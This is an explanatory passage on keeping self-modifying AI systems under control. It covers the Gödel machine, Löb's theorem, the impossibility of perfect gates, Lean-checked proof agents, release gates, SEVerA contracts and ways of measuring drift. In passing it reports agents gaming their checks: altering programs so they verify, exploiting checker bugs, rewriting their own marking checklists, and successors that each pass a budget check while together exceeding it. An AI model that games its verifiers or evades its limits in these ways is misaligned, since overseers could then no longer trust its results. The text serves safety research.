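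The same reader cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was still free to give its broadest conclusions, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

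According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the study. Outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence justifies more or less confidence.

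Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The argument has some merit, but redacting on these grounds lets the company under review decide which evidence the public may see.

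Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, thezvi reports. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material, so another team might interpret it differently. Giving a second outside team the same access would test METR's conclusions without making the evidence public.

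## Proof before every change: the Gödel machine and its limits

Human review and testing both cover only a sample of what the new version does, so a harmful change can pass either one. The Gödel machine, from which the Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name, requires a proof instead. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. The paper is theoretical and doesn't report a working machine.

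### How the machine decides

The Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the outside world using any ordinary learning method, and may start out mediocre. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to the whole machine, including itself.

Developers state the goal as a utility function, a formula that gives a number to each possible future. Schmidhuber's main example is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

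u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the machine's last step, and E is the average over the ways the environment might respond. Developers can choose other formulas, such as the reward in the worst case.

They also write axioms, the statements that every proof starts from.

| Axioms about | Example |
|---|---|
| The hardware | The instruction counter goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere |
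| Rewards and costs | A certain two-bit input adds 3 to the total reward |
| The environment | The next input depends only on the present situation |
| The starting state, including the machine's own code | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory start as 010 |
| Mathematics | The usual rules of arithmetic and probability |
| The goal | The formula for u |

The proof searcher tries out short programs that build proofs line by line. A program can add an axiom, apply a rule of logic to earlier lines, or record the present contents of part of the memory as a fact. It has no other way to add a line, so an invalid step cannot get in. The machine carries out a rewrite when the last line of a proof has the form

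u(switch to the new code at time t) > u(keep the current code at time t).

The time t lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and preparing the switch take time.

### A small rewrite

A hypothetical machine reads address labels and earns one unit of reward for each. It has 800,000 steps left and spends half reading labels, at 100 steps per label, and half searching for proofs. The searcher finds a routine that reads a label in 50 steps. Installing it would take 1,000 of the reading steps.

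The machine would read 400,000 / 100 = 4,000 more labels with its current code and 399,000 / 50 = 7,980 with the new routine. To establish these totals, the proof must show that the new routine gives the right answer for every possible label, whereas a test would try only some of them.

The proof must also account for the option of waiting, because a machine that keeps its current code goes on searching and might soon find an even faster routine. The new routine needs 2,000 reading steps to make up for the time spent installing it, which takes 4,000 steps in all. The proof therefore has to show that waiting would not lead to a better routine in that time. This is possible in principle because the axioms describe the searcher's own code.

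Schmidhuber points out that the machine only has to prove which total is higher, not calculate either one exactly. This may be easy when a change doubles the speed of a frequently used routine.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proves that, assuming the axioms are consistent (they do not contradict one another), any rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", meaning that running the new code now has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. This follows because the value of keeping the current code already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later, so a rewrite with higher expected utility than keeping the current code is also better than waiting for any of those.

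The theorem shows that a change is "optimal" only in the sense that making it now has higher expected utility than waiting for this particular searcher to find an alternative. A 40-step routine for reading labels may well exist. The result depends on the chosen utility function, the axioms and the machine's initial searcher.

Still, the theorem offers strong protection against slow drift. Unlike SEAL's gate, a Gödel machine accepts no change with an expected loss, however small. Each proof also covers the rest of the machine's life, including later rewrites that the current change makes possible.

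Finding a proof can take an impractically long time. The searcher divides its time among all possible proof-building programs and gives less to longer ones. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of about 1 in 10²⁰. If that program needs 1,000 steps to produce the proof, the search will take around 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. The machine could speed up its searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the speed-up helps.

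### Where the anchor lies

The utility function and axioms that people write at the start tie the machine to their goals. Both are stored in memory the machine can rewrite, but it may change its utility function only if it can prove that the change is better according to the existing one. Schmidhuber considers a rewrite that installs a bogus function with enormous rewards. The machine would reject it, because those rewards are worth nothing under the current function. The shop's e-mail assistant, by contrast, could raise its marks just by rewriting its checklist. The machine may also replace or add axioms, for example when it can derive the new ones from the old and they make proofs faster to find.

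The same protection applies to a badly chosen goal. A Gödel machine whose utility function counted signups, like the simulator in the signup experiment, could prove that removing e-mail verification was worthwhile. It would also have no reason to add verification back, since a corrected utility function would usually score worse under the old one. In an extreme case Schmidhuber mentions, the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, and it might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

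The machine can also validly prove that a harmful change is useful if its axioms describe the hardware or the environment wrongly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents of this kind must assume in advance how likely different environments are, and that even learning from experience requires assuming that memory is reliable. Schmidhuber suggests treating the hardware as error-prone, in which case the machine can prove only that statements are probably true. Contradictory axioms would be worse, because any statement could then be proved, including that a destructive rewrite is beneficial.

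Finally, some useful changes can't be proved useful. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine ignores improvements whose value it can't prove, or can't prove in the time available. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much in such cases either. But people often accept an unproven change because it worked in trials.

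### Trusting a successor

A machine that replaces its proof searcher has to judge what the new searcher will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a general version of this problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. Their 2013 draft, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They call this "tiling", after the repeating pattern it creates.

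Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will find actions that the first agent never thought of. It has to prove that any action the axioms prove safe really is safe, which means proving that its own reasoning is trustworthy.

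Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. If a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can already prove X. An agent that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove anything, including that a harmful action is safe.

The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then X is true", and assume the system can prove the statement "If X has a proof, then X is true".

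1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has a proof. Together, the two give a proof of X, and by the assumption X is then true.
2. Step 1 shows that if L has a proof, X is true. That is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
3. L therefore has a proof, and by step 1 X is true. The system has proved X.

According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an agent can prove its successor's axioms consistent only if they are weaker than its own. One could start with a stack of ten extra axioms, each stating that everything below it is consistent, and remove the top one with each new generation. After ten generations, no extra axioms would be left and the agent could no longer approve a successor.

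The label-reading rewrite might avoid this problem, because the same searcher runs whether or not the machine switches, so a fault in its reasoning would affect both sides of the comparison. A rewrite that replaces the searcher with a more powerful one lacks this advantage.

Researchers have proposed several partial solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting the successor to proving theorems for the first agent, or restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. It also develops a logic based on what an agent may assert rather than on what is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the conditions that the proof of Löb's theorem needs, so that designers can build a logic that lacks one of them.

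Another option is to put a fixed proof checker outside the part of the system that changes, as some running systems do. The people who install the checker trust it, so the system never has to prove that the checker is sound. However, the system then can't improve its own rules of proof.

Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors, but *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. It uses versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made any observations. These early results concern idealised agents. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, earlier listed reasoning about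 oneself among the open obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act in.

### No gate can always be right

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its own reasoning. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. This holds whether the gate uses proofs, tests or a judge model.

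The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The incumbent outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

- if the gate accepts the candidate, it outputs 0 and is no improvement;
- if the gate rejects the candidate, it outputs 1 and is a real improvement.

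The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects the candidate. The candidate needs access to its own code, which a standard result in computing (Kleene's recursion theorem) makes possible.

The same difficulty arises even if the gate only has to find one improvement in an endless stream of proposals and can read the code that generates them. Every such gate will fail on some generator. Letting the gate decide randomly doesn't help either. If a randomized gate always finishes and is wrong at most a third of the time on every input, a computer could run it on every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer. That would produce the perfect gate that the theorem rules out.

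A gate can still guarantee that it never accepts a bad change. Rejecting everything achieves this, and so does requiring valid proofs from sound axioms, which can also let some improvements through. But the paper shows that every such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a candidate is better requires proving that the incumbent scores 0, which may be impossible if the incumbent never stops running. The Gödel machine can miss improvements for the same reason.

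The theorem covers only procedures that a computer can carry out, so it doesn't apply to human reviewers. This doesn't show that people do better, and it was people who approved the launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

### Limited tests, and a decline they miss

Once developers limit running time and the number of candidates, a gate can test every candidate. With 100 candidates, 100,000 steps to generate each one and a million steps to test it, this takes about 111 million steps, including a test of the incumbent. The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate to predict the verdict, and that takes longer than the candidate's time limit. It therefore scores 0.

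Exhaustive checking has practical limits too. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, which is a finite number but too many for any computer to examine. The gate above is feasible only because its test covers so little.

A program can also get worse over many updates that all pass a limited test. *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a series of programs in which every update raises the measured score but lowers the true score. Here is the series for ten tasks, where a slow success is a correct answer that arrives after the time limit.

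| Update | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow success fast and turns another into a failure. The gate doesn't detect the loss because it already counted both slow successes as failures. Comparing each version with the first would not help, because the first version's measured score is 0. The paper's remedy is to repeat the evaluation periodically with a longer time limit. The example is artificial, but a loop that rewards speed could easily make the same kind of trade.

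### Whether a guarantee survives the next change

A developer may care more about keeping a safety property than about improvement. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether an algorithm can determine in advance if a property will still hold after a system's next change to itself.

Gumbau Mezquita's answer builds on Rice's theorem. By that theorem, no algorithm can decide from the code of an arbitrary program whether it has a given property of behavior, such as answering every input, unless all programs have that property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. For a broad class of rules, he proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will stay the same after the change. The gatekeeper result is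 closely related, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* acknowledges that its basic theorem is nearly a restatement of Rice's.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can predict whether the next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. His own example shows that this doesn't follow for every rule in his theorem. In the example, the safety property is "answers every input", and the rule produces a next version that answers only the input 0. Every next version lacks the property, so the prediction is easy for a program known to have it. The hard part is finding out whether an arbitrary program has the property.

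His conclusion does hold for some rules. Suppose the next version searches for an input for which the old version outputs 0, and gives no answer until it finds one. Even if the old version answers every input, no algorithm can always tell whether any of those answers is 0, so no algorithm can always tell whether the next version will ever answer.

He also argues that having one general AI supervise another doesn't help, because the supervisor would be just as hard to certify. This argument depends on the supervisor also being free to rewrite itself, which developers can forbid.

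### Proofs about particular systems

These theorems rule out a checker that works for every program and every change, but it can still be possible to prove something about a particular program. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but it is easy to prove that a program that counts to ten and then quits will stop.

Developers can make such proofs easier by restricting what the system may change. Suppose every payment an assistant makes goes through a separate program that blocks amounts above £100, and the assistant can neither alter nor bypass that program. Developers can then prove that no payment will exceed £100 without predicting how the assistant will rewrite the rest of its code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply once developers allow only a small set of changes, though he counts this as a loss of generality. Developers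 can also require a proof with each change and stop the system while they check it, so that the new version doesn't act before they know whether the proof is valid.

Restrictions also make statistical guarantees possible. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, assume that the language model, the reward and the mix of user tasks stay the same while the agent rewrites its prompts, code and tools. They score each task from 0 to 1 and prove that

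overall gain ≥ λ − (1 − Z)δ.

Z is the agent's current failure rate, and λ is the minimum that improvement on failed tasks must add to the overall average. δ is the largest average change, up or down, that the rule allows on tasks the agent already did well. If the agent fails 30% of the time, λ is 0.05 and δ is 0.04, the overall gain is at least 0.05 − 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

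The developer has to estimate these quantities from a sample, so the rule requires subtracting a margin for error before a change is approved. The guaranteed gains then add up over many rounds, while the total chance of a mistake stays within a limit. The developer has to refresh the reference data after adopting each change, because the new version fails on different tasks.

The rule stops approving changes as the agent nears a perfect score because the possible gains become smaller than the losses the rule must allow for. Cai and colleagues show that the developer can approve some improvements beyond that point by measuring each candidate's actual losses on tasks the agent already did well.

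## Fixed invariants in running systems: a Lean proof agent and release gates

No algorithm can certify every change a system might make to itself, but developers can keep one check outside the part that changes and run it every time. Researchers built several such systems in 2026. In one, an agent that rewrites itself gets credit for a mathematical proof only if a separate program, Lean, accepts the proof. Others apply fixed rules to an agent's actions or outputs. The rules held in the developers' own tests. Although the Lean agent got credit only for valid proofs, one version of it was no better at mathematics than the version the run had started with.

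### Why a small checker can be trusted

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematics as code. A person or an AI model states a theorem and writes a proof. Lean's kernel then checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results by one of a few fixed rules. This check is mechanical, even for a proof that may have taken years to find, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why.

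The trusted part can therefore be very small. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) describes this as the de Bruijn criterion, under which a small checker should guarantee all the mathematics in the system. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has several hundred lines of code. *QED at Large* (2020) cites a checker for proofs about machine code with fewer than 2,700 lines. A specialist can read a whole program of that size, which nobody can do with a language model's billions of weights.

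A small checker can still be wrong. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. According to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug. The Lean (2026) release notes of July 22 describe an earlier kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

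A second, independently written checker offers some protection. One called nanoda did not have the Collatz bug. But according to the Lean (2026) notes of July 28, Kumar could write a single proof that exploited both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another checker, which runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one. It is written in Lean itself, so Carneiro could begin to prove it correct.

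Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text, led Lean to mark a nonsensical proof as correct. A loop that rewards accepted proofs also rewards any trick that gets a false proof accepted, so a developer has to keep the checker up to date as the agent evolves.

### An agent that can rewrite everything except the judge

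*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* describes a system with a workspace that the agent may rewrite and a trusted runtime that it may not change. The workspace contains the agent's prompts, tools, method for writing proofs and the code it uses to edit itself. The trusted runtime contains Lean, the problems and the scoring. One language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, writes the proofs and edits the agent, and its weights stay the same. The starting agent was deliberately crude. It wrote one proof, checked it once and stopped.

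Each change goes through five steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and the parent edits its workspace through a restricted interface.
2. Quick tests confirm that the new agent runs and returns output in the right form. Passing them earns no marks.
3. The agent tries each problem in a separate process, using a copy of its workspace. It returns a proof, an outline of the argument and its own verdict on whether it succeeded.
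4. The runtime ignores that verdict, attaches the proof to its own copy of the theorem and runs Lean on the result.
5. The share of problems solved becomes the agent's score, and the agent joins the archive.

The runtime supplies the theorem, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. The runtime also rejects `sorry` and `admit`, placeholders that let a proof skip a step, and it reverses or rejects any tampering with its files. One agent built a search tool that launched another program, which the runtime forbids. It crashed on nearly every problem, and its successor dropped the tool.

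The runtime's checks may still have a gap. Successful agents came to use `native_decide`, a command that settles some statements by compiling and running code. These proofs depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and the paper does not list `native_decide` among the commands the runtime rejects. It reports no sign that an agent exploited this.

### Harder problems and a misleading scale

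Unlike the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the Lean system keeps its judge fixed and changes the problems. Its benchmark has 76 problems at three levels: one-step warm-ups, school competition problems, and problems from the Putnam, a university contest. After each generation, if the best agent has solved more than 30% of the problems, the system retires up to six that every agent in that generation solved. A replacement comes from the next level up if the best agent has solved at least 70% of the problems at the retired problem's level, and otherwise from the same level.

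To compare scores across benchmarks, the system runs the best agent again on the new problems and updates a difficulty coefficient:

new coefficient = old coefficient × (score on the old problems / score on the new problems).

For example, if the best agent's score falls from 40% to 32%, the coefficient rises from 1 to 1.25, and every later score is multiplied by 1.25. By the end of the run, the coefficient had reached 3.17.

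The researchers also tested selected agents on 244 competition problems that the search never used. Each rescaled score below is the agent's benchmark score multiplied by the coefficient listed for its generation.

| Agent | Rescaled benchmark score | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.37 | 12.7% |
| Generation 2 (c12) | 0.69 | 38.9% |
| Generation 9 (c52) | 0.68 | 11.9% |
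| Generation 15 (c144) | 0.96 | 45.1% |
| Best agent from a run with fixed problems | – | 32.0% |

About four fifths of the gain from 12.7% to 45.1% had come by the second generation. The useful inventions were simple. Agents learned to read Lean's error messages and try again, and to check that a theorem existed before citing it. More ambitious methods, which split a proof into smaller results, appeared repeatedly but did worse, partly because the agents had trouble recombining the pieces. Goedel-Architect, a human-designed system built around a different model, solves 99.2% of the same held-out problems.

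The evidence that changing the problems helped is weaker. The researchers ran each version once. They tested nine agents from the run with changing problems but only two from the run with fixed problems, so the run with changing problems had more chances to produce a high result.

The rescaled scores were badly wrong in generation 9, when they rated c52 equal to c12 even though c52 solved fewer than a third as many held-out problems. Choosing the best agent by its score may explain part of this error. A top score is usually partly luck, so it tends to fall when the agent runs again, and the formula counts that fall as extra difficulty. The coefficient rose 11 times during the run. If each rise were only 3% too large, the final coefficient would be 38% too high (1.03¹¹ ≈ 1.38). Criterion drift can build up in small steps like these even though Lean's standard for a valid proof never changes.

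### Release gates and deliberately broken models

Most of what an agent does isn't a proof, but developers can still state rules for its actions. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes Antaḥkaraṇa, an open-source program that runs agents under six standing invariants. Every new release must preserve them. In plain words, five of them are:

- an agent can act on the outside world only with a token that a control program has issued for that particular action;
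- the system may make its own rules stricter, but only a person may approve looser ones;
- every decision, whether a model or a person makes it, goes into a log that reveals later tampering;
- the control program works with digital fingerprints of the content, so it need not store sensitive material;
- developers write the acceptance test for a feature before they write the feature.

The other is that a feature costs nothing until someone uses it.

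To check the rule about tokens, Soni wrote a simplified model of the control program and ran a checker on all 291 states the model can reach. No action went ahead without a valid token in any of them. The check also showed that an agent does nothing after a supervisor stops it and that nobody can use a token twice.

A faulty checker might approve everything, so Soni also ran it on models he had deliberately broken. In one that let an action bypass the token, the checker found a four-step sequence that led to the violation. It also found an eight-step sequence in which an agent kept acting after a stop order, and a five-step sequence in which a token was reused. If a later edit makes the checker miss any of these faults, the release fails. The method covers only the faults that someone thought to plant.

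The simplified model can also differ from the real code. Soni therefore replays records of actions through the model and fails the release if the model rejects any record. The model accepted a million legal records and rejected a record containing a bypass. The million records were synthetic, so they are limited evidence of how the program behaves in ordinary use.

Over six later releases, the program gained long-term memory, parallel tool use, groups of agents and a loop that improves its own abilities. Soni reports that the original six invariants held throughout, unchanged. The first of these releases needed no new invariants, and the other five added 26, along with 37 more broken models, all of which the checkers caught. The number of tests grew from 122 to 563.

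In a trial with a small language model, the self-improvement loop raised accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. It rejected one candidate that had become more confident but not more accurate, and another that had become less accurate. Both decisions were based on verified answers, not on the model's stated confidence.

Soni, the paper's only author, also built the program, the checkers and the broken models. He calls this self-grading the "fundamental limitation" of his results and plans to invite outside attacks. An outside reviewer might start with the claim that all six invariants held, because the exhaustive check of the original core covers only three properties, and two of those, the stop order and the single use of tokens, are not separate items on the list of six.

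### A safe answer when the model fails

A system that checks its outputs also needs something to do when one fails. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a formal contract and a fallback to every call an agent makes to a language model. The model gets up to five attempts to meet the contract, and after each failure it receives a list of the conditions it broke. If all five attempts fail, the fallback, a simple program, supplies the output.

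One task uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks whether a program meets its specification. The agent must add annotations that help the verifier complete its proof. Some agents cheat by changing the program to make it easier to verify. The contract therefore requires that the output differ from the original only in its annotations, and the fallback returns the original program unchanged.

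The guarantee covers every valid input and every possible setting of the model's weights. Every output that reaches the user has either passed the check or come from the fallback, which the verifier has already proved always meets the contract. Training can therefore change how useful the model is, but cannot cause a violation. The proof assumes that the user's checks are correct and that the Dafny code was translated faithfully into the Python used in the experiments.

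In the table below, "success" on the two Dafny benchmarks means the verifier accepted a program the agent had not altered. In the customer-service tasks, the agent must resolve a request, and the contract enforces company policy on each action.

| Task | Success without contracts | Violations without contracts | Success with contracts | Outputs from the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 84.8% | 5.1% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
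| DafnyBench | 79.2% | 7.9% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| Retail customer service | 49.4% | 10.3% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Airline customer service | 44.7% | 25.5% | 52.6% | 21.6% |

No task had any violations with contracts. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the contracts also raised success by closing off shortcuts, which forced the search to find better methods. The Dafny results support this. But the customer-service gains are only about four conversations out of 97 for retail and three out of 38 for airlines, so they could easily be due to chance.

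The researchers also trained a model on a set of maths word problems. Its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.0%, with no violations before or after training, as the proof predicts.

A contract doesn't make a system useful, however. The fallback alone would never break a rule, but it would succeed on only about 5% of the HumanEvalDafny and customer-service tasks. Even the full system, which broke no policies on the airline requests, failed to resolve nearly half of them.

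### What the formal statement leaves out

A checker can establish that a proof follows the rules, but people have to decide whether the theorem means what they intend. The Lean manual lists this among the things a user must take on trust. Software has the same gap. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, an article shared by bumbledraven (2026), describes two bugs in a program with Lean proofs. One was in the software that runs Lean programs. The other let an attacker make the program stop responding, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out.

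Some intentions are easy to write down, such as that the shop's e-mail assistant must never change a file outside its own folder. A program outside the assistant can enforce this by handling every request to write a file. It follows any shortcuts to find the file's real location and refuses the request unless that location is inside the folder. The answer is always yes or no, and any two engineers would agree on it. Soni's program confines its agents in a similar way.

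"Answers remain honest" is much harder, because honesty depends on what evidence the assistant had, what the customer will understand and what the assistant left out. There is no agreed formula for this, so a developer might substitute a rule a computer can check, such as "every answer cites a source". One of Soni's later invariants likewise requires an answer's evidence to be external and cited.

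Now suppose the assistant improves itself by keeping changes that increase sales. A customer asks whether a jacket is waterproof. The first version replies that it will keep out only light rain, and cites the care instructions. A later version replies that customers love it in wet weather, and cites a review. Both answers cite a source, but a customer who relies on the second will probably get wet. In an invented example, 100 replies from each of the first, tenth and twentieth versions might all pass a check that only requires a citation, while the cited source supports the answer in 96, 88 and 75 of them respectively.

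A stricter rule helps only a little. The developer could require an exact quotation, which a computer can easily check, but the assistant might quote "keeps you dry" and leave out "in a light shower". The developer would need a person or a judge model to check whether the source supports the whole answer, and that check would have the weaknesses of those anchors.

A precise limit can still fail to do what its developer intended. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each successor inherits the full limit, both can pass their own checks while together spending 200. The developer meant to limit the whole system but wrote a rule about each agent. Zhu and Wang propose a ledger outside the agents that divides the parent's remaining budget among its successors, and restoring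 an old version of an agent does not restore what it has already spent.

### Gradual change under a fixed rule

Invariants are a strong defence against slow drift in the properties they cover. A fixed limit does not fall as the system declines, unlike a pass mark based on the previous version. For example, a program that enforces a £100 limit on an assistant's payments will block a payment of £101, whether the payments reached that amount in one jump or in fifty small steps.

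But developers can't tell from a pass whether the system is drifting toward the limit. If the average payment rises from £20 to £95 over twenty versions, every version still passes, although the assistant has plainly changed. Developers can detect some of this drift by recording how close each version comes to the limit. In a system like SEVerA, they could track how often the fallback takes over. A rise from 5% to 40% would show that the model was getting worse at meeting its contract, even though violations stayed at zero.

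A rule that allows change in only one direction can still permit drift. Soni's system may tighten its own policy without human approval, and in one demonstration it lowered the risk score at which it notifies people from 0.80 to 0.59, a cut of about a quarter. Five cuts of a quarter would lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.19, and people might get so many notices that they stopped reading them. The invariant would allow this, though the system also tests each new policy on recorded cases, which should catch some of the drift.

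A property that no rule covers can change without warning. The Lean agent's rules guaranteed that every credited proof was valid, but not that the agent would keep finding as many proofs. Only the held-out problems showed that c52 had lost all of the earlier gain. Tracking such losses requires measuring how far the system has moved as well as checking rules, which is why a framework called SAHOO combines constraint checks with a drift score.

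## Measuring slow drift: the SAHOO drift index

A gate that compares each candidate only with the incumbent, as SEAL's does, can let small losses add up. If it allows a 5% loss each time, ten accepted versions can leave the system about 40% worse (0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60). Comparing every candidate with the first version, under the same 5% limit, would stop this at the second step, when the total loss reached almost 10%.

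Small losses are also hard to detect. At 80% accuracy, a score on a 400-question test has a standard error of 2 points. If two versions are tested on separate sets of questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a loss of half a point from one round to the next is only about 0.2 standard errors. A statistical test that wrongly flags 2.5% of unchanged versions as worse would flag about 4% of versions with this loss.

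After twelve rounds the total loss is 6 points, or about two standard errors. The same test would catch this decline slightly more than half the time if it compared the latest version with the first. A developer would need about 100,000 questions per version to catch a half-point loss in a single round 80% of the time.

### Which version to compare with

Drug regulators call this problem "bio-creep". Some trials only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, so a series of approvals can gradually lower the standard. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same risk in medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved only algorithms that stayed fixed, but in 2019 it proposed letting companies update their algorithms under rules agreed in advance.

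Feng and colleagues count an update as acceptable if no measure of performance falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. They compared a "Reset" policy, which tests each update against the current version, with a "Baseline" policy, which tests it against the first version.

Under Reset, requiring each update to improve something does not prevent creep. Suppose the margin is 5 points, and each update to a diagnostic program raises the share of sick patients it detects by 0.5 points but lowers the share of healthy patients it correctly clears by 4 points. Each update is acceptable, but after five of them the first share has risen by 2.5 points and the second has fallen by 20.

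Comparing each new version with the first would stop that decline, but it would still let a system lose its later gains. A program that had improved from 70% to 85% could fall almost to 70% and still be better than the first version.

In their simulations, bio-creep was common under simple policies like these. Feng and colleagues designed two policies that limit the rate of bad approvals over the whole series of updates. These greatly reduced bio-creep and still approved most of the useful changes. The limit is guaranteed only if every update is tested on newly collected data, and the simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such methods lose their guarantee when the data change.

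A self-improvement loop can compare each candidate with the first version, the current version and the best earlier version. The developer has to keep the old versions runnable to test them on new questions.

### Adding up small losses

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, combines evidence from many rounds, so a series of small losses can trigger an alarm even if no single loss would. To watch for a decline, the developer calculates

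Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

where zₜ is how far the score in round t falls below a fixed baseline, in standard errors. The slack, k, keeps ordinary variation from building up. The total starts at zero and never goes below it, so a long run of good scores cannot offset a later decline. The chart signals when S passes a threshold, h.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, explains that k is usually half the shift the developer wants to detect quickly. For a shift of one standard error, k is 0.5, and the chapter uses a threshold of 5. The table applies these settings to the 400-question test, with a baseline of 80% and a loss of half a point per round. The table leaves out random error to keep the arithmetic simple.

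| Round | Accuracy | Shortfall in standard errors (z) | Running total (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 78.5% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 78.0% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 77.5% | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 77.0% | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 76.5% | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 76.0% | 2.00 | 5.25 |

The alarm comes in round 8, after a loss of 4 points. An ordinary control chart, which tests each score separately and signals when one is more than three standard errors from the baseline, would not signal until round 13.

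The CUSUM detects the decline because it compares every version with a fixed baseline of 80%. If the developer compared each version with the previous one instead, every shortfall would be about 0.18 standard errors. That is less than the slack, so the total would stay at zero however long the decline lasted.

Real scores vary from round to round. The textbook chapter simulates 15 measurements with a standard deviation of 5, whose true average rises from 50 to about 56.5 at the eighth measurement. No single measurement is far enough from 50 to set off an ordinary control chart. A CUSUM for detecting increases climbs from 0.1 to 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, just under 5 and then 5.9, so it signals at the twelfth measurement.

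### False alarms, delay and reused questions

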